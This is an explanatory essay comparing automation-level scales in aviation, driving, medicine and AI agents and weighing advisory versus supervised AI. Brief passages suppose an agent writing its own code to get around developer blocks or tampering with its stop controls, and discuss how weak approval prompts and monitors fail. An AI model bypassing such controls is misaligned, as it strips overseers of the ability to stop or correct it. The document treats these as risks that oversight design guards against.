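# Where to place AI between advisory tool and autonomous controller

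## The scale from advice to autonomous control

A level of automation is a position on a scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine deciding and acting alone. The scale covers machines such as autopilots, cars that keep their lane, and programs that flag suspicious X-rays. A machine's level depends partly on what the technology can do and partly on choice, since a developer can require a person's approval even when the machine could act alone. The same choice applies to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through several steps, using tools that change their environment. A company can let an agent edit files and send messages unattended, or require approval before each step.

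The best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their sensors and mechanical arms. They were especially interested in supervisory control, in which a computer runs short stretches of the job while a person gives it orders, watches and steps in. Their scale has ten levels, which describe how much of the job the computer does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, still traces its autonomy levels to them.

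### The ten levels

The table paraphrases the levels as restated in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reprints that paper's list.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
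| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Saying yes or no |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a limited time unless the person vetoes it | Objecting before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking |
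| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | Hearing about it, perhaps |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the options before a person chooses, and levels 7 to 10 differ mostly in what the computer tells the person afterwards. The most important step is from level 5, where the computer acts only if the person approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the person objects. From that step on, the computer goes ahead even if the person doesn't respond.

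Suppose a computer proposes to restart a failing server at three in the morning, and the engineer on duty is asleep. At level 5, the server stays down until the engineer wakes up. At level 6, with a ten-minute veto window, the server restarts at ten past three, whether or not that is a good idea. An inattentive supervisor therefore delays the action at level 5 but lets it go ahead unchecked at level 6. Which is worse depends on the task. An hour's delay to a customer refund does little harm, while a few seconds' delay in avoiding a collision can kill people. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, thought that automation should take control where a person must act within a well-defined window, at least to give the person time to recover. He then asked how long the automation should wait before taking control, and whether designers can define such situations well.

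Other scales also separate approval from veto. In Gawron's summary, Endsley and Kiris's five-level scheme of 1995 distinguished "consensual AI", where the human concurs before the system acts, from "monitored AI", where the human can only veto. Sheridan's 2014 version has nine levels because it omits the one at which the computer decides whether to report, but approval is still at 5 and veto at 6.

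For an AI agent, the check at level 5 is usually an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow one proposed action before the agent carries it out. The prompt protects against errors only if the person reads it. Someone who clicks yes every time has in practice moved the system up the scale, even though its design has not changed.

Ten levels are more than most arguments about AI need, and some researchers would drop numbered scales altogether. Aviation, driving, medicine and agent design also have scales of their own, with different numbers of steps. Three broader terms are enough to compare them:

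- Human-directed assistance: the system informs, suggests or carries out single steps, and a person decides. Levels 2 to 4 belong here.
- Supervised action: the system acts, and a person must approve its actions or watch and intervene. Levels 5 and 6 belong here.
- Full delegation: the system decides and acts within stated limits, and its designers do not count on a person to catch its errors in time. Levels 8 to 10 belong here.

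Level 7 can be either supervised action or full delegation, regardless of what the manual calls it. It is supervised action only if a person reads the reports soon enough to stop or reverse a mistake.

The "stated limits" of full delegation usually include an operating domain, the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, such as certain roads, patients or software environments. The fallback is the person or machine that must bring the situation to safety when the system fails or reaches those limits. *Confidence Horizon for a Dynamic Balance Between Drivers and Vehicle Automation* describes one level of driving automation at which the driver still has to serve as the fallback, and a higher one at which the driver takes over again once the car has left its operating domain. Both involve a handoff, a transfer of control from system to person or back. Under full delegation,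 the fallback during operation has to be a machine, such as a car that can pull over and stop by itself.

### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number describes a machine only crudely if the machine does several different things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine different levels. A smoke alarm gathers and interprets information by itself and leaves the response to whoever hears it. With a washing machine, a person inspects the laundry and picks the programme, and the machine carries it out. The ten-level table applies to the third function, choosing an action, and its levels fit the other three only loosely.

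If the functions are treated separately, a designer doesn't have to choose a single level of autonomy for the whole system. A hospital could fully automate the search through a patient's records and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed criteria for setting the levels. The primary criterion is how a given type and level of automation affects human performance. Secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action are. They put reliability second because automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it, and can add the work of coordinating with the machine. A machine that does its own part better than a person would can still make the overall result worse if the people around it become bad at the part they have kept, which is often noticing when the machine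 has gone wrong.

Sheridan lists reduced situation awareness, complacency, over-reliance and unbalanced workload among the effects researchers have found when automation takes the person out of the decision loop. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Sheridan's example of its loss is the crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, had not broken down, but during the approach it changed to a mode in which it does not control airspeed. Neither the two pilots at the controls nor the observer noticed the change. The aircraft lost height and then speed, an attempt to climb away at 100 feet failed, and the landing gear and rear fuselage hit the seawall.

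Complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. It is easily confused with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available evidence contradicts it. When software calls a scan clear, a complacent doctor does not look at the scan, while a doctor with automation bias sees a shadow on it and still accepts the software's result. The vigilance decrement, the fall in a person's detection of rare signals as time on watch passes, can affect even someone who does not trust the machine at all.

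These problems affect different levels. Automation bias matters wherever a person weighs a recommendation, including at the advice and approval levels. The vigilance decrement matters most where a person watches for long periods and only occasionally has to act, as at level 6 and in the supervised version of level 7. At higher levels, there is less human performance to protect during the task, so the decision has to depend more on the secondary criteria of reliability and the consequences of error.

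### One agent, three designs

Take an agent that looks after the checkout of an online shop. One evening a growing share of payments starts to fail.

The agent first acquires information: error messages, memory readings and the record of recent software changes. At a low level of automation, an engineer would open the screen for each of these by hand. At a high level, the agent collects everything and shows the engineer only what it ranks as relevant.

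Next the agent analyses the information it has. The failures began four minutes after a new release went live, and memory use has climbed since, so the agent concludes that the release has a memory leak.

Then it has to choose a repair. Restarting the service is quick, but the leak will come back. Adding servers allows more time but costs money. A rollback to the previous release removes the cause, but it also removes whatever else the new release fixed. It can also go badly if the new release changed how the database stores orders.

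Finally the agent carries out the repair. It issues the commands and checks that payments are going through again.

Three versions of this agent could have the same AI model and the same skill at every step, and still sit at different levels:

| Function | Advisory design | Approval design | Autonomous design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
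| Analysing it | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Choosing the repair | Level 4: agent suggests a rollback, engineer decides | Level 5: agent proposes a rollback, engineer approves or denies it | Level 7: agent chooses a rollback and reports it afterwards |
| Carrying it out | Engineer enters the commands | Agent enters them after approval | Agent enters them at once |

The top two rows are identical, which limits the protection the approval design gives. An engineer who sees the proposed rollback also sees the agent's evidence and diagnosis. If the real cause is a fault at the bank that processes the payments, and the agent never looked there, nothing on the screen will suggest it. To catch the mistake, the engineer has to gather information independently, which is the work the agent was meant to save.

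Microsoft sells an agent of this kind for its Azure cloud, the Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). Its settings correspond closely to the three designs. Microsoft's 2025 preview documentation describes a read-only mode, in which the agent inspects and reports on applications and advises on what to do. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a review mode, in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it, and an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts immediately and reports what it did.

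Microsoft recommends review mode for security alerts and for incidents in production, the live systems that customers use. It recommends autonomous mode for incidents in staging and development, which are test environments, and for routine jobs such as daily health checks and cost reports. In the terms of the 2000 model, this mostly sorts tasks by how serious the consequences of an error would be.

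Microsoft recommends a trial period to judge an agent's reliability. The team starts in review mode, observes the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switches to autonomous mode for the kinds of incident where it consistently approved them. This is sensible if the engineers examined each proposal, but a team that approved everything unread would have the same record of consistent approval and would then remove the check because of it. A team could collect better evidence over the same weeks by recording whether the approved repairs fixed the fault.

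### Capability, authority and responsibility

The three checkout agents have the same capability (what a system can do) but different authority (what it is allowed to do). A more capable agent need not be more independent, though people often assume it must be. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and separately from its capability. The paper illustrates this with a single agent whose model, tools and computer environment stay fixed. The agent receives the same research request at each of five levels of autonomy, which range from the user directing the work to the user only observing. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can use only a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

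Authority has at least two parts, and the Azure agent keeps them separate. Its run mode determines whether it must ask before acting, and its permissions determine which resources it can reach. Both must allow a change to Azure infrastructure. If the agent lacks a permission, it must request temporary access, even in autonomous mode. An owner can therefore let an agent act without asking and still keep it away from a payment database, without relying on anyone to watch it at the time.

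Responsibility is about who answers for the result, and writers on AI agents disagree over whether it transfers with the task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as only the transfer of authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability. This broader definition makes sense when one company hires another, but it is harder to apply to the checkout agent. If a rollback wipes out a night's orders, nobody can fine the agent or take it to court, so the loss falls on the engineer who approved the repair, the manager who switched on autonomous mode, the vendor, or some combination of them.

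A person can also be held responsible for harm they had no real chance to prevent. An engineer who gets forty approval prompts an hour has the authority to refuse any of them and will probably be blamed for approving a bad one, but does not have time to judge them. Blaming that engineer is unfair and will not prevent the next bad repair. A supervised design needs a person who has the authority to stop the machine and the information, skill and time to use that authority.

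Sheridan saw the same difficulty in cockpits and air traffic control. When hardware fails, he wrote, the failure is usually detectable, and the blame can go to the automation or to whoever designed, installed or maintained it. More often, blame is harder to assign because the weather was unusual, nobody designed the software for exactly those circumstances, or someone slightly misunderstood what the automation was doing. People can switch the automation off and take over by hand, but they need time to work out what has gone wrong, sometimes much longer than the designers expected. Sheridan wanted developers to have a policy that clearly allocates authority and responsibility.

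## How aviation, driving, medicine and AI agents divide the scale

Aviation, driving, medicine and AI agent design each have their own levels of automation, and people often apply the numbers from one field to another. To check whether two levels match, it helps to ask who monitors the system while it works, who takes over when it can't continue, who is responsible for the result, and whether the scheme requires a stated operating domain.

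### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, sorts AI systems by how much authority the user keeps. The levels are still guidance. EASA covered the lower ones in a March 2024 concept paper, and in June 2026 it proposed a new issue that extends to the highest level, with comments due by August 12 (EASA, 2026). Binding rules are further off. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on a first set of proposed rules closed in March and that EASA had still not answered them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

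In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels. At level 0, software gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 is cooperation or collaboration between a person and an AI, and level 3 is advanced automation. The 2024 concept paper, in which EASA built on the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues, subdivides the upper three:

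- Level 1A, augmentation: the system gathers or analyses information for a person.
- Level 1B, assistance: the system helps a person choose what to do. It may show several options, or just one to accept or amend, such as a suggested radio frequency.
- Level 2A, cooperation: the system acts under a person's direction and may take decisions, all of which the person can override. A pilot can abandon a landing that the system has decided to continue.
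- Level 2B, collaboration: the system takes some decisions relatively independently and redivides the work with the person as conditions change. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the pilot of an aircraft with a reduced crew.
- Level 3A, safeguarded automation: the system decides and acts, and a person steps in after an alert. An operator might oversee a fleet of drones and end one drone's flight when an alarm sounds.
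- Level 3B, non-supervised automation: no person takes part.

FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a contest at EASA's September conference, would probably count as level 1B. It helps a cockpit crew compare options and identify uncertainty, and its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

Throughout level 2, a person monitors the system and is the fallback. At level 3A, the person only responds to alerts, so they can help only with failures that trigger one. If a drone's software has the wrong position and no other instrument shows a different one, the operator gets no alert. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the proposed new issue, describes one possible remedy, "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person.

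The person stays accountable at levels 1 and 2. That is a lot to ask at level 2B, where the person has only partial authority according to EASA's table. Who remains responsible at level 3 is unsettled, and EASA's September paper lists it among the questions for regulators to raise.

EASA requires applicants to define the system's operating domain, including the geography, weather and other conditions in which it will work, and to plan for times when it performs badly. They must also give the system a single fixed level, the highest it can reach in use, and choose the higher one if in doubt. A separate rating covers how serious a failure would be, and the 2024 paper would at first keep machine learning out of the most critical functions whatever its level.

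### Driving

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes the driving scale as J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (current edition 2021). The scale has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). It covers only systems that do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis, so it excludes systems that only warn the driver of a hazard.

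At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at level 2 it controls both. From level 3 upwards it performs the whole driving task, including detecting and responding to other vehicles, people and objects.

Suppose a ladder falls off a lorry in front of a car on a motorway. At level 2, the driver has to be watching the road and must brake if the car does not react to the ladder. The car may give no warning that it has failed to detect it.

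At level 3, the car has to detect and avoid a ladder in the road. The person in the driver's seat can look away from the road, but cannot sleep or move to the back. If heavy rain is about to take the car outside the conditions it is designed to drive in, the car signals the person to take over and keeps driving long enough for a typical person to respond. The person must also react without a signal to some faults, such as a broken steering part that anyone in the seat would feel.

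At level 4 the car has to cope with the rain as well. If it cannot continue, it brings itself to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, for example on the hard shoulder. It may offer the person the controls, but it has to reach safety even if nobody responds, so the passenger can sleep. Level 5 works the same way, but its operating domain is not limited, so the car can drive on any road a typical driver could manage.

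The car takes over the duty to monitor at level 3 and the duty to be the fallback at level 4. Level 3 is awkward because a person with no duty to watch must still take over at short notice. Some carmakers have since withdrawn this arrangement from sale. In the three broad terms, level 2 is supervised action and levels 4 and 5 are full delegation. Level 3 is closer to supervised action because safety during the drive still depends on a person.

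SAE International has had trouble explaining the difference between levels 3 and 4. Its summary chart, as Heavy Duty Trucking describes it, uses blue and green to separate the levels that need human supervision from those that do not. Levels 3 and 4 therefore have the same colour, although of the two only level 4 lets the passenger sleep. GlobalSpec reports that the 2021 revision of J3016 tried to clarify the difference, including the role of the "fallback-ready user", the person who must be able to take over at level 3.

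SAE International's *J3016* assigns driving duties but not legal blame. An earlier edition (2016) lists being descriptive rather than normative among its aims. Who pays after a crash depends on the law where it happens. J3016 also assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the whole car, so one car can be at level 3 on a motorway and level 1 in town.

### Medicine

The American Medical Association maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their work. An appendix to those codes sorts medical software into three classes by what it does for the doctor. Assistive software detects clinically relevant data without analysing it, for example by marking spots on a mammogram. Augmentative software analyses or measures the data to produce a clinically meaningful result, such as the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. In both of these classes, a doctor still has to interpret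 and report the result. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time.

The autonomous class has three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a doctor must act to put them into effect. At level II, it starts the next step but alerts a doctor, who can override it. At level III, it starts treatment or other management, and a doctor who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it. These levels resemble suggestion, veto and after-the-fact correction on the ten-level scale. "Autonomous" therefore refers mainly to how the software reaches its conclusion, not to who acts on it.

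For the assistive and augmentative classes, the doctor monitors the software, acts as the fallback, and is responsible for the report. Under the AMA's separate policy on AI, the developer of autonomous software must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. The classes themselves do not require a stated operating domain.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different line to draw, between software that it regulates as a medical device and software that it does not. Congress took some decision support out of the legal definition of a device in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of that exemption. Software has to meet four criteria:

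1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or sensor, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the legal wording, under which the professional should not have to "rely primarily" on the software.

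Alerts about drug interactions and prioritised lists of treatments are among CITI Program's examples of software that typically meets the third criterion.

The third criterion is also where FDA's position changed most in 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that gave a single selected solution instead of a list of options was a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). On the ten-level scale, that put the boundary between level 3 (a few options) and level 4 (one suggestion). The 2026 guidance drops that wording. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. A review by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), considers this a softer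 stance within the same overall approach.

FDA also stopped treating time-critical decisions as a reason to fail the third criterion, according to the National Law Review. Time pressure still makes the fourth criterion harder to meet, since a doctor with thirty seconds to act cannot review much. Urgency can also affect whether software counts as a device. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, also from a law firm, summarises an example in which software that predicts future heart risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and lab results can be exempt, while software that predicts an imminent event is a device.

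Device status does not indicate how automated medical software is. Software that marks a shadow on an X-ray is a device even if a radiologist checks every image, because it analyses an image. A program that reads a patient's notes and recommends a drug may be exempt, even if a busy doctor follows it without question. The exemption assumes that a clinician monitors the program and acts as the fallback, but it does not settle who is liable for a mistake. The maker of a software device must state its intended use, often a particular condition in a particular group of patients. This intended use is medicine's closest equivalent to an operating domain.

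### AI agents

The five levels of Feng and colleagues take their names from the user's role. The research request in their example asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent handles it differently at each level:

- Operator (level 1): the user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and offers to complete code while the user charts the data.
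- Collaborator (level 2): the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The user keeps the hypotheses and data analysis and hands over the reading. When the agent meets a paywall, the user decides whether to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- Consultant (level 3): the agent leads, and asks the user which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but cannot take control.
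- Approver (level 4): the user lists in advance which actions need approval. The agent shows its plan without waiting for feedback and picks datasets itself. It comes back for passwords, for access to an analysis tool and for a yes or no to its proposed report format.
- Observer (level 5): the agent works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report with code and figures. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

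The levels describe control and don't assign legal responsibility, though Feng and colleagues think the operator level suits work where a lack of user involvement could have legal consequences. The levels also don't include an operating domain. Feng and colleagues would add one through "autonomy certificates", issued by an outside body, which would state the highest level at which an agent may run with a given model, set of tools and environment. Giving the agent a new tool, such as one that can change a database, could invalidate the certificate.

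Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an earlier scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023), a framework for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It has six levels of autonomy, starting with no AI. At the next three levels, a person uses AI as a tool for small parts of a task, as a consultant for more substantial help, or as a collaborator on equal terms. At the fifth, AI leads as an expert while a person gives guidance, and at the sixth it works alone as an agent. A second scale rates performance. Better performance makes the higher autonomy levels possible, but they are not right for every task. The autonomy scale does not specify a fallback or who is legally responsible.

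Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further in keeping the two apart in *Separating Capability from Permission*. The scheme they developed at ExxonMobil has five levels of capability (C1 to C5) and five of allowed autonomy (A1 to A5). An agent does single tasks when asked at A1 and gives advice at A2. At A3 it carries out whole workflows under supervision, and either a person approves its actions or the organisation can reverse them or limit the harm. At A4 people set goals and constraints but do not approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies and boundaries.

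Reviewers first rate an agent's capability, which sets the highest autonomy level they may consider. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they lower the level until it is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the application needs a redesign. The paper applies the method to a data engineering agent in use at the company, and the agent's allowed level is lower than its high capability rating would permit. An agent's autonomy should also not exceed the accountability the organisation is ready to accept. At A5, the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable for the result.

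The risk step is useful because it makes reviewers justify each increase in autonomy. The capability limit is harder to defend. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their table restricts the least capable systems to A1. For example, a simple rule that blocks payments from expired cards can run unattended even though it has almost no capability.

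### The schemes side by side

The last column shows whether the scheme itself calls for a stated operating domain.

| Scheme and level | Who monitors | Fallback | Who is responsible | Operating domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation 1 | Person | Person | Person | Required |
| Aviation 2 | Person, who can override any action | Person | Person | Required |
| Aviation 3A | System; person answers alerts | Person, after an alert | Unsettled | Required |
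| Aviation 3B | No person | Machine | Unsettled | Required |
| Driving 1 and 2 | Driver | Driver | Left to the law | Yes |
| Driving 3 | Car | Person, usually on request | Left to the law | Yes |
| Driving 4 | Car | Car | Left to the law | Yes |
| Driving 5 | Car | Car | Left to the law | Unlimited |
| AMA assistive and augmentative | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor | No |
| AMA autonomous | Software; doctor may contest the result | Doctor, less directly from I to III | Developer, under AMA policy | No |
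| FDA-exempt decision support | Clinician | Clinician | Left to the law | No |
| Agent: user as operator or collaborator | User | User | Not assigned | Only with a certificate |
| Agent: user as consultant | User, mostly when asked | User, by pausing the agent | Not assigned | Only with a certificate |
| Agent: user as approver | User, for listed actions and obstacles | User, when asked | Not assigned | Only with a certificate |
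| Agent: user as observer | User may read logs | User, with an off-switch | Not assigned | Only with a certificate |
| *Levels of AGI*, 1 to 5 | Moves from person to AI | Not assigned | Not assigned | No |
| Allowed autonomy A1 and A2 | Person | Person | Organisation and person | Limited to single tasks or advice |
| Allowed autonomy A3 | Person | Person, helped by reversal | Organisation | Limited to a workflow |
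| Allowed autonomy A4 | No one at each step | Person, for exceptions | Organisation | Fixed constraints |
| Allowed autonomy A5 | No one at each step | Not assigned | Organisation | Policy boundaries |

### Where translation fails

The same level number means different things on different scales. Level 1 in aviation covers advice, which the driving scale, J3016, leaves out. Level 1 in J3016 is a car that controls its own speed or steering. Names also differ in meaning. For Morris and colleagues, a "consultant" is an AI that a person asks for help, but for Feng and colleagues it is a person whom the AI asks. The "approver" in Feng and colleagues' scale also has less control than a person at level 5 of the ten-level scale, who approves each action. Feng's approver sees only the listed actions and the obstacles that the agent cannot resolve, and the agent does everything else unchecked.

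Another difficulty is that an agent can change level within minutes. Imagine that the owner of a small firm asks an agent to deal with unpaid invoices. The agent searches the accounts and suggests which customers to chase, and the owner chooses (human-directed assistance). It then drafts reminders, and the owner approves the first five one at a time (supervised action). The owner then clicks "allow for this session", and the agent sends forty more by itself (full delegation).

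EASA's rule would give the whole session the highest level it reached, because of the last click. J3016's rule would assign a level to whichever feature is in use. This works reasonably well in a car, where the driver deliberately switches a feature on. But the owner of the firm may not realise that one click has changed the level for forty emails. Setting levels for kinds of action would be more useful, so that the agent could search the accounts freely and still need approval for every message to a customer.

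The users differ as well. EASA asks applicants to list a system's users with their roles, training and skills, but anyone can open an agent on a laptop. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user, so a design with an "approver" could have no human check.

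A car's level also makes sense only if the car can detect the limits of its domain. A level 3 feature might work only on motorways, below a certain speed and in dry weather, and the car has to notice when it is about to leave those conditions. The example agent of Feng and colleagues has a file system, a terminal and a web browser. That list describes its environment, but the browser gives it access to the whole web, and no signal as clear as rain on the windscreen shows when the agent has reached the limit of its competence. An autonomy certificate would help when someone adds a tool, but not much when the tools stay the same and the agent opens a website unlike any that its developers tested.

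The biggest gap between cars and AI agents is in how safely they can stop. A car with a fault is usually safer on the hard shoulder than still driving. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old database, some in the new one and some in both. The off-switch at Feng's observer level can leave work half-finished in the same way, and a person has to notice the trouble and press it. The most autonomous agent on Feng's scale therefore still has a human fallback, which a level 4 car does not need.

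How much a stop helps depends on whether someone can reverse the action. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent working in a version-controlled repository, where engineers can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. Developers can often build something closer to a car's safe stop. An agent can work on a copy of the files, hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, or group database changes so that all or none take effect. These measures have to be in place before the agent starts, and none of them can take back an email that a customer has already read.

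## The case for human decision or human supervision

People who want humans to stay in control of AI disagree about how much it should be allowed to do by itself. Some would only let it assist people, under their direction, wherever a mistake could do serious harm. Others would let it act while a person approves or monitors its work, and would give it more authority as it proves reliable.

### Keeping AI advisory where the stakes are high

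Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give up more control. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, rank agents by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model determines. At the lowest of five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote, and at the third it chooses a tool and the tool's inputs. At the fourth, it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, which the researchers call a fully autonomous agent.

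Up to the fourth level, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around that block in a way its developers did not foresee.

Even without such a breach, an agent can fail in ways that are hard to predict, because steps that are safe separately can do harm together. Suppose an agent managing a hospital's staff rota cancels a shift that looks like a duplicate and moves a nurse who has worked too many hours. Either change would be fine alone, but together they leave a ward without a nurse overnight. Errors also compound, since each step builds on the last. A person who makes the decisions has a chance to stop the process at every step.

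Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for human judgment before an irreversible act. But those people could check other systems, unlike an engineer who sees only the checkout agent's own evidence.

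The claim that risk rises with autonomy is based on reasoning rather than measured rates of harm. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from surveys, case studies, product marketing and news reports, and considered how more autonomy would affect each of fourteen values. They concluded that safety, security and privacy get worse, while efficiency and helpfulness can get better or worse. A system with more control can plausibly do more damage when it fails, but the expected harm also depends on how often it fails and how often a person would fail at the same job. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent.

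The paper opposes only full autonomy and favours "semi-autonomous" systems that keep some human control. Someone who wants AI to stay advisory has to take the argument further and say that, if every transfer of control adds risk, AI should advise but not act where the stakes are highest.

Medical bodies come closer to that conclusion. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that strengthens a doctor's judgment without replacing it. It allows AI to work independently in specific, well-defined tasks, but always under human accountability. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the stricter principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*.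 The new policies also cover insurers that use AI to decide which treatments to pay for. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the AMA opposes replacing a doctor's review of these decisions with even "semiautonomous" systems.

Accountability is a large part of the case for human control in medicine. A doctor who chooses a treatment can explain the choice to the patient, and a court or licensing board can hold the doctor responsible for it. If software makes the choice, the patient may not know whether to complain to the hospital, the vendor or the doctor on duty.

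The law can make someone answerable without requiring that person to decide each case. The AMA's policy on liability, for example, makes developers of autonomous software answerable for misdiagnoses. A doctor who makes the decision also has a chance to prevent the harm. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

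Advice-only AI is easiest to defend where a decision can wait. An oncologist can take a day to consider a treatment plan, but a collision-avoidance system must act before a person can respond.

### Letting AI act under supervision

In May 2026, AI developers, government safety institutes, academics and civil society groups met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, came with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, the tenth of which is about human oversight.

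People cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, so the principle calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. People can approve an action beforehand, monitor the agent as it works, review actions in batches, or use other AI systems to help them monitor it. The agent's owners can relax the approval requirements only as it demonstrates that it is reliable.

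An agent that books travel for a company, for example, can compare fares without asking, because a poor search does no harm. It can reserve a refundable room and report it afterwards, since someone can cancel the next day. It needs approval before it buys a non-refundable flight. After some months of good bookings, the company might let the agent buy cheap flights without approval but still require it for expensive ones.

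Supporters favor this arrangement mainly because it saves human attention for the decisions that need it. An employee who approves three flights a week can check each one properly, which would be impossible with three hundred fare searches. The company also learns how the agent performs in real work while its mistakes still do little harm. A system that only gives advice also leaves a record, but that record doesn't show whether the system can carry out its suggestions correctly.

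A related principle from Singapore, interruptibility, requires that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions when supervision reveals a problem. The agent must not be able to tamper with these controls, and the developer has to build them outside the part of the system that plans and reasons.

A remaining difficulty is deciding in advance which actions are risky. If the agent makes that judgment itself, it will not ask for approval when it mistakes a risky action for a safe one. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for any payment above $500, avoids this problem but cannot cover every kind of harm.

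Another reason for human supervision is that it takes a lot of evidence to show that an agent is reliable. Suppose an AI travel agent makes 200 bookings without an error. If each booking has the same independent chance of error, *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^200. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so the company cannot confidently rule out an error rate that high, which would mean about 150 mistakes in 10,000 bookings a year. The company can tolerate this for refundable rooms. When a single mistake would be a disaster, a few weeks without an error is far too little evidence, and a new model or tool makes the old record less relevant.

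### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

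- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

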